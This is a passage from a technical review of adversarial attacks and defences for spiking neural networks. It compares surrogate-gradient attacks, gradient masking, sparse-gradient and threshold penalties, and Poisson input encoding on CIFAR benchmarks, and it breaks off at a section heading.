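The D term flattens the surrogate for neurons whose distance fluctuates, because M alone could be too low for them. M starts at 1 and D at 0, so all neurons begin with the same, fairly flat surrogate. For a neuron that stays exactly 0.1 from its threshold, these formulas give a sharpness of 3.5 after ten attack steps, 22 after fifty and 31 after a hundred, so a ten-step attack would end before the neuron had adapted.

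The measurements fit the theory. With A = 0.87, the vanishing degrees across the network clustered around 0.867, while with a fixed arctangent surrogate they were widely scattered. Sharpness values at the same neurons and time steps also hardly correlated between images, so a single setting per neuron would not have suited every image.

### An optimiser for unreliable gradients

Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel whose inaccurate gradient points up at one step and down at the next jumps back and forth by the full step. Wang and colleagues' optimiser, Stable Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (SA-PGD), damps this movement. It keeps two fading sums for every pixel, where g now stands for the gradient of the loss at the pixels and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values over all of them:

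m ← 0.5 · m + g/‖g‖₁

v ← 0.8 · v + g²/‖g²‖₁

x ← clip(x + clip(η · m/√v, −η, η))

The sum m is momentum, and v tracks how large the pixel's gradient has recently been, regardless of sign. The inner clip prevents any pixel from moving by more than η in one step, and the outer clip keeps the image within ε of the original. The step limit η shrinks during the attack by the same rule as in APGD. If a pixel's gradient keeps its size but flips sign at every step, the pixel builds up a third as much momentum as one with a steady gradient, so before clipping it moves a third as far.

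This is close to the Adam optimiser, apart from the inner clip. Without the clip, the attack did better than APGD when it ran for few steps but fell behind in longer runs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to oversized steps. SA-PGD, which includes the clip, had the highest success rate at every number of steps they tried.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

The main targets on CIFAR-10 were 19-layer residual networks of LIF neurons with direct encoding and four time steps. Wang and colleagues trained them with four methods: plain adversarial training, RAT (the method behind SNN-RAT), TRADES, and plain adversarial training with a penalty that favours sparse gradients. They then attacked with 100 steps at ε = 8/255. The table gives success rates for plain adversarial training, RAT and TRADES, with HART as the best of the earlier attacks:

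| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Standard surrogate, APGD | HART, SA-PGD | ASSG, APGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.7% | 75.4% | 79.5% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| RAT | 80.0% | 70.8% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% | 79.6% |

The paper doesn't define its success rate, but it is most likely the share of all test images that the network misclassifies under attack, including those it would have misclassified anyway. A rate of 88.4% exceeds the network's 78.7% accuracy, so it can't be the share of all images that the attack changed from correctly to incorrectly classified. It is also unlikely to be a share of the correctly classified images, because every success rate on CIFAR10-DVS is a multiple of 0.1%. That fits a full test set of 1,000 recordings but not the 800 or so that each network got right.

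On that assumption, robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. It falls from 24.6% to 11.6% for plain adversarial training, from 29.2% to 13.6% for RAT and from 33.7% to 20.4% for TRADES. If the attacks had covered only correctly classified images, the final figures would be lower, at 9.1%, 10.9% and 16.6%.

RAT was designed for spiking networks, but under the best attack it adds only two points to plain adversarial training. TRADES, which comes from work on conventional networks, adds almost nine. Xu and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues trained their own RAT networks, with five-step attacks at the full 8/255, so their result is not another test of the SNN-RAT weights that Özdenizci and Legenstein downloaded.

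The new optimiser, SA-PGD, didn't help with the standard surrogate, where attacks succeeded on 75.1% of images, compared with 75.4% using APGD. With ASSG, it raised the success rate by more than four percentage points, so a better optimiser apparently helps only when the surrogate provides a useful gradient.

To measure how much adaptation contributes, Wang and colleagues searched for the best fixed sharpness for each of five surrogate shapes. On the network with plain adversarial training, attacks using these fixed surrogates succeeded on 77.9% to 84.0% of images, and attacks using the adaptive versions succeeded on 86.8% to 89.5%. For the triangle, the shape used in training, the success rate was 75.1% with the training surrogate, 81.1% with the best fixed sharpness and 89.5% with an adaptive one. So about two fifths of the triangle's gain required only a better fixed sharpness for the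 whole network.

Wang and colleagues didn't include Özdenizci and Legenstein's ensemble in their comparison. Attacks that use different fixed surrogates often succeed on different images, so an ensemble of the five tuned ones might have closed part of the gap.

The choice of surrogate also changed which network appeared most robust. Under SA-PGD with the standard surrogate, networks with 19, 31 and 43 layers kept 24.9%, 25.7% and 28.2% robust accuracy, so robustness appeared to increase with depth. With ASSG, they kept 11.6%, 12.6% and 8.6%, so the deepest network was the least robust. A gradient that passes through more layers also passes through more surrogates, which gives it more chances to vanish or become inaccurate.

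### The parallel spiking neuron

An ordinary spiking neuron has to process its time steps in order, because each potential depends on whether the neuron has just fired and reset. The parallel spiking neuron, a design from 2023, has no reset and can compute all its steps at once. If X[s] is the input current at step s, then

V[t] = Σₛ W[t,s] · X[s]

S[t] = 1 if V[t] ≥ B[t], and 0 otherwise

Training sets the weights W[t,s] and the thresholds B[t]. With four time steps, there are sixteen weights and four thresholds. A leaky neuron that never resets is a special case of the parallel neuron. With a leak factor of 0.9, the leaky neuron's potential at the third step weights the four inputs by 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. The parallel neuron can learn any other weights, including negative ones and ones that let later inputs affect earlier steps.

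Bu had called for research on other neuron types, and Wang and colleagues tested a network of parallel ones. The table gives approximate robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under SA-PGD, all after plain adversarial training and with four time steps:

| Neuron | HART | Standard surrogate | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, input scaled by one minus the leak factor | 20.5% | 24.9% | 11.6% |
| Leaky, input not scaled | 26.5% | 26.9% | 17.6% |
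| Integrate-and-fire | 34.8% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| Parallel | 56.6% | 21.4% | 1.4% |

The attack succeeded against the parallel network 43.4% of the time with HART, 78.6% with the standard surrogate and 98.6% with ASSG. The network had almost no robustness despite its adversarial training, but a tester who relied on HART would have concluded that the neuron more than doubles robustness. The order was the same on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy was 21.1% with HART, 9.4% with the standard surrogate and 1.2% with ASSG.

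HART gives each neuron a single slope, averaged over the time steps. That is probably a poor description of a neuron in which the same input can raise the potential at one step and lower it at another. HART's failure is consistent with Wang and colleagues' objection that its derivation may not hold for other neuron models. RGA can't attack this network because it needs a fixed threshold and a reset. ASSG uses only each neuron's distance from its threshold, so it works with any neuron that has a threshold.

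The standard surrogate's result, 21.4%, is more worrying than HART's. A second attack would have shown that HART's figure was wrong, but 21.4% is ordinary for an adversarially trained spiking network and close to the results for the other three neurons, so a tester would have had no reason to look further.

The same table gives some evidence that the leak improves robustness. The integrate-and-fire neuron differs from the leaky neuron with unscaled input only in having no leak, and its network kept 9.5% accuracy under the best attack, against 17.6% with the leak. Hao and colleagues had found the opposite. However, the two leaky networks differ by six points, almost as much, even though their neurons can compute exactly the same functions, because larger weights make up for the scaled input. That difference must come from training or from how close the attack got to each network's true robust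 accuracy, and either could also explain the apparent effect of the leak.

ASSG was the best gradient in every configuration except Poisson input, where HART was slightly ahead.

### Rankings that change with more steps

RGA and PDSG both beat the standard surrogate attack in the papers that introduced them, but they did worse than it in Wang and colleagues' tests with 100 steps of APGD. Against plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, RGA succeeded on 63.9% of images and PDSG on 69.3%, compared with 75.4% for the standard surrogate. The order was the same on the version of the leaky neuron with unscaled input, which the earlier papers had used (63.5%, 65.8% and 71.9%), so the type of leaky neuron doesn't explain the difference from their results.

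Wang and colleagues blame the shortness of the earlier tests, which ran PGD for at most ten steps. A gradient that raises the loss quickly at first scores best in a short test even if it soon stops making progress. In their loss curves, the standard surrogate and HART reach a higher loss than ASSG in the early steps but a lower one later. Hao and colleagues had already found RGA weaker than the standard surrogate under PGD, so its original advantage did not hold consistently even in short attacks.

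The attack needs far more steps than most papers have used. After 100 steps, the loss had levelled off for all the other gradients but was still rising for ASSG. In Wang and colleagues' longer runs, the ASSG loss began to level off only near 1,000 steps, and even then the success rate was still rising slowly. The robust accuracies from 100 steps are therefore upper limits. Adjusting other settings also lowers them. For example, giving D more weight in the formula for α raised the success rate on the plain network from 88.4% to 89.3%.

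A separate group's results show that the number of steps can reorder defences as well as attacks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, tested directly encoded networks on CIFAR-10 as baselines for a new encoding. They tried several surrogates as well as RGA and reported the strongest attack. These are robust accuracies at ε = 8/255:

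| Network and training | 10-step PGD | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, plain | 17.18% | 14.06% |
| VGG-11, RAT | 19.05% | 13.15% |
| WideResNet-16, plain | 18.64% | 15.17% |
| WideResNet-16, RAT | 20.45% | 13.12% |

RAT is more accurate than plain adversarial training on both networks after ten attack steps, but less accurate on both after fifty. RAT kept a small lead at 100 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so it remains unclear whether it improves on plain adversarial training. Both methods clearly give some protection, because Liu and colleagues' undefended networks had zero accuracy after ten steps.

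### Training against a weak attack

The need for hundreds of steps also matters for adversarial training, because the inner attack on a spiking network usually takes only five to ten. Wang and colleagues trained their own networks with five steps of 4/255. They conclude that such weak attacks severely compromise adversarial training and call for better ones.

This is an inference, since they did not train a network with a stronger inner attack and measure the benefit. One obstacle to doing so is computing time. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, 100 steps of SA-PGD on a batch of 256 images took 15.4 seconds with ASSG and 11.3 seconds with the standard surrogate. At these speeds, an inner attack of 100 ASSG steps would take about 84 hours for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with about three hours for five steps with the standard surrogate.

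Evidence from conventional networks suggests that gradient quality matters more than the number of attack steps, and that even one step can be useful if the gradient is exact. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a conventional ResNet-18 against single-step attacks, with safeguards to keep training stable. The network kept 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, nearly the same as the best result with multi-step training.

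Pan also showed that training can fail without the safeguards. Partway through training, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (a single pass through the training images), while the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training. Around the same time, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%. The network had learned to mask its gradient instead of becoming robust.

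Something similar could happen in a spiking network if a poor surrogate weakens its inner attack. That would fit Özdenizci and Legenstein's suspicion that direct adversarial training mainly protects against the surrogate used in training, and it could explain why the parallel network ended up with 1.4%. Testing this would require tracking a network's accuracy under ASSG across training epochs, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

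### Comparison with conventional networks

Wang and colleagues conclude that the field has significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks. They base this on comparing new measurements with old ones. They tested no conventional network with the same architecture and training, so their results do not establish that spiking networks are less robust than conventional ones.

For a rough sense of scale, the best known robust accuracy for a conventional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 73.71% in April 2026, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. The model is a very large WideResNet trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. In July, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models in this category and found none from later than 2024, so the record dates from 2024 or earlier.

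Even this leaderboard contains a small case of gradient masking. The MeanSparse network scored 75.28% in the standard test, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced the network's unusual operation with an approximation in the backward pass lowered the score to 73.10%.

A small conventional network is a fairer benchmark for Wang and colleagues' 19-layer spiking networks. In Pan's comparison, a ResNet-18 given ordinary multi-step adversarial training and no extra data had 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 50.5% when its weights were averaged over training. In Wang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, the best spiking network, trained with the sparse-gradient penalty, had 23.0% accuracy, and the one trained with TRADES had 20.4%.

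That gap is large, but it can't all be attributed to spikes, because the attacks and training recipes also differ. Özdenizci and Legenstein's conventional source networks kept between 21% and 53% accuracy under 20-step PGD, depending on how they had been trained. The missing control is a network of the same design with ReLUs instead of spiking neurons, trained with the same five-step recipe and attacked for the same number of steps.

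### Near-total success on undefended networks

In April 2026, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-PTSD*, reported success rates above 99% in most of their settings, with 15 steps of PGD and a perturbation bound of only 2/255. Instead of improving the surrogate, they changed what the attack tries to achieve. It picks one hidden layer, finds the neurons that fire more than average on ordinary images, and adds a term to the loss that rewards silencing them. To push an image towards a particular wrong class, it instead makes the neurons associated with that class fire as often as possible. (The name comes from an analogy with over- and underactive brain regions in post-traumatic stress disorder.)

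The extra term may help for a reason unrelated to the analogy. Its gradient starts at the chosen layer instead of the output, so it passes through fewer surrogates before reaching the pixels. In one test, Jin and colleagues removed the ordinary loss and kept only the term for silencing neurons, and the attack still succeeded on 97.4% of images.

On a directly encoded ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.1% of images, compared with 88.5% for HART, 74.5% for RGA and 62.9% for PDSG. It was much less successful on networks with Poisson input. None of the target networks had adversarial training or any other dedicated defence, so these rates aren't comparable with ASSG's 88.4% on an adversarially trained network. They count against the claim of inherent robustness, because a quarter of the usual perturbation fooled several ordinary spiking networks on almost every image.

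## Sparse gradients and distance from the firing threshold

In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the most robust network was trained with both adversarial training and a penalty that favours sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024) set out the theory behind this penalty in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, the best-developed argument that training can make a spiking network robust by design.

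### A bound on a ratio

Liu, Bu and colleagues began with the observation that a spiking VGG-11 copes well with large random noise but fails under small adversarial perturbations. They wanted to narrow the gap. Let f be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The random vulnerability is the average squared change in f when every pixel moves by an independent random amount of up to ε. The adversarial vulnerability is the largest squared change that any perturbation within ε can cause. For a small enough ε, they proved that

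3 ≤ adversarial vulnerability / random vulnerability ≤ 3 · ‖g‖₀

where g is the gradient of f with respect to the pixels and ‖g‖₀ is the number of its non-zero entries.

The bound is easy to derive if f is nearly linear around the image. An attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that its gradient indicates, which changes f by ε·Σ|gᵢ|. Random noise partly cancels, and its average squared effect is ε²·Σgᵢ²/3, since a number drawn evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. The ratio is therefore

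3 · (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²

With k non-zero entries, this ratio is at most 3k, reached when all those entries are the same size. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so the ratio can reach 9,216. If only 300 of the values had a non-zero gradient, it could not exceed 900.

The theorem limits the ratio but not the adversarial vulnerability itself. Multiplying every entry of the gradient by ten makes both vulnerabilities a hundred times larger and leaves the ratio unchanged. A network can therefore have a very sparse gradient and still be easy to fool by changing a few pixels.

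### Which gradient the bound concerns

The theorem assumes that surrogate gradients have made the spiking network differentiable, so g is the surrogate gradient. The network's true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a small enough ε changes no spikes, so both vulnerabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the random vulnerability isn't zero. The bound therefore applies to a smooth function that replaces the network and whose gradient is the surrogate gradient. Gygax and Zenke found that such a function generally doesn't exist for a network with several layers.

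The number of non-zero gradient entries, ‖g‖₀, also depends partly on the attack. An attacker who uses a narrower surrogate sets more entries to zero and lowers the bound without changing the network.

Liu and colleagues also argue informally that the penalty should bring each image close to a local minimum of f, "rendering attackers unable to generate adversarial examples through gradient-based methods". If the image is at a minimum of f, small changes can't lower the probability of the correct class. But if only the surrogate gradient is flat there, the effect they describe is gradient masking.

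### The penalty in training

Minimising the number of non-zero entries directly is computationally intractable, so Liu and colleagues penalise the sum of their absolute values. Differentiating this sum would require a second backward pass through the first, and they found that spiking networks wouldn't train that way. They estimate the sum from two forward passes instead:

penalty = λ · |f(x + h·sign(g)) − f(x)| / h

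Here h is a small step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compute f by comparing only the spike counts of the correct class and its strongest rival.

The penalty has a firmer basis than the theorem because the surrogate only supplies a direction, while the forward passes measure how much the real network's output changes. When Liu and colleagues raised λ, the gradient became smaller overall as well as sparser, which should reduce the adversarial vulnerability itself and not just the ratio. In this respect the method resembles TRADES.

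They tested it more thoroughly than most defences for spiking networks, with an ensemble of surrogates and rate-based gradients. The results below are for a Wide ResNet (a broad residual network) of integrate-and-fire neurons on CIFAR-10. The two attacks used ε = 8/255, and the random noise reached 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random noise | 50-step PGD | 10-step APGD |
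|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sparse-gradient penalty | 86.6% | 86.3% | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial | 91.0% | not reported | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Both | 85.6% | 81.9% | 36.7% | 29.0% |

Generating random noise requires no gradient, so gradient masking can't explain the noise results. Noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 26 points and the penalised network's by only 0.3. The penalty evidently made the network's output steadier under noise, although that doesn't guarantee robustness to changes chosen by an attacker. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by five to seven points, which Liu and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

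### Networks with sparse gradients by design

Luu and Luu (2026) argue in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* that some networks have sparse gradients without any penalty. They studied SEW-ResNet, a spiking residual network in which each block combines its output spikes with its input spikes. They encoded the input with phase coding, which represents a pixel's brightness as a series of binary digits, each worth half the one before.

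Without any defence, their 50-layer network had 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with a published 22.7% for an SNN-RAT Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 16.0% and 11.3%. The undefended networks were much less accurate on unaltered images, with 73.3% compared with 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 38.9% compared with 69.3% on CIFAR-100.

Luu and Luu traced much of the sparsity to max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a small window, so all the other values get a gradient of zero in the backward pass. In an 18-layer version, 38% of the entries at the pooling layer were zero. When Luu and Luu used average pooling instead, which spreads the gradient over the whole window, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 25.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73.8% to 75.8%. They attribute this trade-off to the chain rule, because the gradients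 for the pixels and for the early weights pass through the same later layers, where zeros block both the attack and learning.

To rule out masking, they checked that the gradient's size stayed stable across the network's operations. This can detect a vanished gradient, but not one of normal size that points the wrong way. Max pooling over spikes can easily produce a misleading gradient. If four neurons in a window are all silent, making any one of them fire would change the pooled output from 0 to 1, but the backward pass gives a gradient to only one of them. If two are firing, silencing the one that gets the gradient does not change the output.

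An attacker could test the same network with a denser gradient by keeping max pooling in the forward pass and using average pooling only in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for operations with poor gradients. Luu and Luu changed the pooling in the network itself, so their comparison can't separate robustness from masking. Phase coding raises a similar problem, because splitting a brightness value into binary digits is a step function, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack's gradient passes through it.

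A robust accuracy of 40.6% without any defence is hard to believe on this evidence. The best adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests kept 23.0% accuracy under a much stronger attack. Luu and Luu themselves call for testing networks with very sparse gradients against stronger attacks.

### One neuron at two distances

Another way to make gradients sparse is to keep membrane potentials away from the threshold, and this has two effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and a potential of 0.8, and the attacker uses a triangular surrogate that reaches 0.5 on either side of the threshold. Training then lowers the potential to 0.4, so its distance from the threshold grows from 0.2 to 0.6. What this achieves depends on how far the permitted changes to the image can shift the potential:

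| Largest possible shift | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | cannot flip | cannot flip |
| 0.4 | can flip, gradient available | cannot flip |
| 0.7 | can flip, gradient available | can flip, but the gradient is zero |

In the middle row, the extra distance gives real protection. In the last row, an attacker can still make the neuron fire, but the attacker's gradient no longer reveals this. A triangle extending 1 on either side of the threshold would have a slope of 0.4 at this distance and restore the gradient.

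The distance alone can also mislead because it can grow without making the neuron harder to flip. If training doubles a neuron's weights and bias and moves its potential from 0.3 to 0.6 below the threshold, it also doubles the effect of any perturbation of the neuron's input. A perturbation that used to shift the potential by 0.4 now shifts it by 0.8, so the neuron flips in both cases. The only difference is that the potential is now outside the surrogate's window. The neuron is better protected only if the distance grows by a larger factor than the shift an attacker can cause.

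Three kinds of test can separate the two effects. Attacks with wider or adaptive surrogates should find the hidden flips, and so should attacks that use no gradient. The third test is to run the original and perturbed images through the network and count the spikes that change. This needs no surrogate once the perturbed image exists. A low count under a weak attack proves little, so the perturbed images should come from the strongest attack available.

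### Keeping potentials out of the surrogate's window

*MPD-SGR* adds a training penalty on the share of potentials that lie inside the surrogate's window. It models each channel's potentials as a normal distribution. If μ is their average position relative to the threshold, σ their standard deviation and γ the surrogate's reach, the share is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With γ = 1, μ = −0.5 and σ = 0.5, about 84% of the potentials get a gradient. With μ = −1.5 and σ = 1, only 30% do. Training with the penalty moved both quantities in these directions, lowering the average potential and increasing the spread.

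In these networks, a learned scale factor in the normalisation layer helps to set the spread σ, but a larger factor also amplifies any perturbation that reaches the layer. Some of the reduction in Ω that comes with a wider spread may therefore remove gradients the attacker uses without making neurons harder to flip.

On CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 trained with the penalty kept 20.6% accuracy under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, while a baseline with only weight regularisation kept 0.9%. With adversarial training, the penalised network kept 33.4% and SNN-RAT's method 23.0%. But the main attack used a triangular surrogate that is nonzero only within 1 of the threshold, the same range that training had cleared of membrane potentials. The paper also tried a rate-based gradient and trained networks with three other surrogates, but it did not report an attack that widens the surrogate to fit the new distribution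 of potentials. The potential-dependent surrogate from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* would be a natural choice, since its width grows with the spread of the potentials.

The penalty has some effect that masking can't explain. Under uniform random noise of up to 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.4% to 64.2% with the penalty, but from 72.8% to 49.9% for the baseline. Transferred examples also reduced accuracy less than white-box attacks did, so that comparison showed no sign of masking.

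*MPD-SGR* reports that its networks pass all five of Athalye and colleagues' tests, but one of these passes is questionable. As ε grew, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only to 10%, the level of random guessing, whereas an attack with no limit on ε should bring it close to 0%.

### Adding noise to the neurons

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, combine a similar penalty with random noise. Their method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), penalises every potential that comes within a margin δ of the threshold:

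penalty = average of max(0, δ − |U − θ|)

The weight of this penalty starts near zero and rises during training because a large initial weight prevented the network from learning well. Some neurons still stay near the threshold because the task requires it. TGO therefore adds Gaussian noise to the potentials, so that the probability of a spike changes gradually as a potential crosses the threshold.

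With a noise variance of 0.4, as in their experiments, raising the potential of a neuron at the threshold by 0.1 makes a spike about 6 percentage points more likely. Without noise, the same shift could switch the neuron from never firing to always firing. However, the noise makes neurons that the penalty has moved away from the threshold slightly more sensitive. At a distance of 1, a shift of 0.1 changes the firing probability by almost 2 percentage points, whereas without noise it would have no effect.

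TGO and *MPD-SGR* offer a second theoretical argument that doesn't depend on surrogates. It divides the possible images into regions where every neuron keeps the same firing pattern, treats the network as linear inside each region, and uses the steepest slope to bound the damage. This works for ReLU networks, whose output is continuous. In a directly encoded spiking network, the output is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, and the bound leaves out the jumps. Having fewer neurons near the threshold may well put fewer borders within an attacker's reach, but this bound doesn't prove it.

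The results depend strongly on the length of the attack. These are robust accuracies for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training | 7 steps of PGD | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGO alone | 11.67% | 6.14% | 1.52% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 21.15% | 17.45% | 14.41% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial with TGO | 42.52% | 35.01% | 24.76% | 20.11% |

TGO alone had almost no robustness left after 40 attack steps. The gain from adding it to adversarial training shrank from 21 points to 7, and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 did slightly worse with TGO than without it (6.59% against 7.52%). Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran APGD on the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, averaging the gradient over three runs to reduce the effect of the noise. TGO's lead over the sparse-gradient penalty fell from 4.5 points after 7 steps to 0.3 after 40.

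They also tested the two parts of TGO separately, which gives the most direct evidence about the effect of distance from the threshold. On a CIFAR-100 VGG-11 trained with SNN-RAT's method, the margin penalty alone raised accuracy under one-step FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2%, but lowered it under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. This would be expected if moving potentials away from the threshold mainly made the gradient harder to follow. Noise alone raised accuracy to 25.2% under FGSM and 9.1% under PGD. But noise also makes the attacker's gradient random, so the gain under PGD needs to be tested with enough gradient averaging.

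### The penalty under an adaptive attack

Wang and colleagues' attack, which fits the surrogate to each neuron's distance from the threshold, provides such a test for Liu and colleagues' penalty. A neuron that stays 0.6 from its threshold eventually gets a surrogate slope of about 0.11, whereas the fixed triangle in the example above gave it zero. They trained their own networks with and without the penalty, using adversarial training in both cases. The table compares the standard surrogate under APGD with the adaptive surrogate under their new optimiser:

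| Dataset and training | Success, standard attack | Success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with the penalty | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 88.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with the penalty | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, adversarial | 36.1% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, with the penalty | 36.3% | 43.6% |

If the success rates cover all test images, as seems likely, the stronger attack reduced the penalised CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 39.2% to 23.0%, so more than a third of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the standard attack. Robust accuracy with plain adversarial training also fell, from 24.6% to 11.6%, so the penalty's advantage shrank only from 14.6 points to 11.4. On CIFAR-100 the advantage hardly changed, and on CIFAR10-DVS it appeared only under the stronger attack.

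Most of the penalty's benefit therefore remained under an attack designed to find hidden gradients. The penalty also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by less than one point, a smaller drop than in the original experiments. Giving more weight to the attack's fluctuation term D raised both CIFAR-10 success rates by about the same amount and left the gap between them at 11.4 points.

These results support the penalty more than the theory of sparsity behind it. The penalty directly discourages changes in the real network's output, and it makes gradients smaller as well as sparser. Testing whether sparsity itself helps would require comparing networks whose gradients have the same overall size but different numbers of non-zero entries, and attacking each network with a surrogate that adapts to it.

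## Random input encoding as a defence

The robustness advantage of spiking networks has been hardest to remove when they use Poisson encoding, which turns each pixel into a random spike train. Poisson-encoded networks keep a substantial share of their accuracy under attacks that leave directly encoded networks with almost none. Sharmin and colleagues named the encoder as a source of robustness in 2020. Part of the effect could come from randomness making the attacker's gradients unreliable. Any real robustness beyond that could be a benefit of noise in general, which a conventional network could also have.

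### How attackers handle random spikes

The attacker first needs a gradient through the encoder, whose output is 0 or 1. Bu treats the encoder as the identity in the backward pass. The average output for a pixel of brightness x is x, so its derivative is 1. The forward pass still uses random spikes.

The resulting gradient belongs to a single random draw, but the network will make a new draw when it classifies the finished image. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which encodes the same image K times and averages the gradients:

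g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇L(encodingₖ(x))

Suppose the gradient at one pixel varies between draws with a standard deviation three times its average. If the variation is roughly normal, a single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, averaging ten draws does so 85% of the time, and averaging 100 does so almost always. A pixel whose average gradient is a tenth as large, with the same standard deviation, needs 100 times as many draws for the same reliability.

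Averaging gradients over many random encodings removes noise but not systematic error. The expected loss is linear in the probability of any one input spike, so the correct gradient is the average difference between the loss with that spike and the loss without it. The attack estimates this difference from a surrogate gradient at an input of 0 or 1. Because adding or removing a spike changes the input by a full unit, the estimate can be poor however many encodings the attacker averages.

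### One step beats five

Bu attacked a Poisson-encoded VGG-11 without a leak that ran for 16 time steps and classified 86.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacks used ε = 8/255 and had these success rates on correctly classified images:

| Attack | Standard surrogate | Rate gradient (RGA) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| FGSM, twice the time steps for the gradient | 56.8% | 60.5% |
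| 5-step PGD | 51.9% | 57.1% |

PGD was a weaker attack than FGSM with both gradients, which is the first of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. One possible reason is that each of PGD's five steps follows a different random draw, so some pixels move back and forth and end up well inside the bound, while FGSM moves every pixel to the edge of the bound.

Doubling the number of time steps used to compute the gradient gives the encoder twice as many random draws per pixel, which reduces the noise in each pixel's average rate by 29%. The higher success rates show that this noise had weakened the attack. Even so, the network kept 34.2% accuracy under the best attack, while a directly encoded VGG-11 with the same number of time steps kept only 0.15% under RGA with PGD.

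### Averaging ten encodings

Wang and colleagues ran a stronger test, with 50 attack steps and ten encodings per step. Their networks had leaky neurons, four time steps and plain adversarial training. The table gives the highest success rate that any of their attacks reached, and the robust accuracy this implies if the rates cover all test images, as seems likely:

| Dataset and encoding | Unaltered images | Best attack | Robust accuracy |
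|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, direct | 78.69% | 88.44% | 11.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Poisson | 71.81% | 63.60% | 36.40% |
| CIFAR-100, direct | 51.90% | 93.19% | 6.81% |
| CIFAR-100, Poisson | 44.97% | 81.15% | 18.85% |

Poisson encoding lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images by about seven points but tripled its robust accuracy. This is the best evidence of a protective effect among the cases so far. The network's robust accuracy was still below the 44.3% that a conventional ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training achieved under AutoAttack in Pan's comparison, although the training recipes and attacks differed.

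The attack on the Poisson networks was probably further from full strength than the attack on the direct networks. It ran for half as many steps, and the adaptive surrogate (ASSG) had little time to adapt. Wang and colleagues slowed ASSG's running averages by raising their decay factor from 0.9 to 0.99, because the potentials fluctuate under Poisson input. By the formulas given earlier, a neuron that stays 0.1 from its threshold has a sharpness of 2.9 after 50 steps at this setting, slightly below its starting value, compared with 22 at the original setting. This may be why HART, which doesn't need to adapt, did slightly better than ASSG here.

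Comparing the optimisers also suggests that some noise remained. On the directly encoded CIFAR-10 network with the same training, SA-PGD did not improve on APGD with the standard surrogate. On the Poisson network, it outperformed APGD with all six gradients, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. SA-PGD's momentum combines gradients from successive steps, which works like additional averaging. APGD may do worse because it sets its step size by comparing losses that are random.

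More encodings per step would therefore probably lower the 36.4%, but Wang and colleagues did not vary the number, so it is unclear by how much. *RSC-SNN* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of the effect for a related encoding that adds Gaussian noise to the image. Averaging reduced accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 28.7% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 58.9% to 48.9% on another with more noise. On two CIFAR-100 networks, it reduced accuracy by five to seven points. Averaging removed about a fifth of the measured robustness, but the attack behind these figures had only seven steps.

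### The TinyImageNet result

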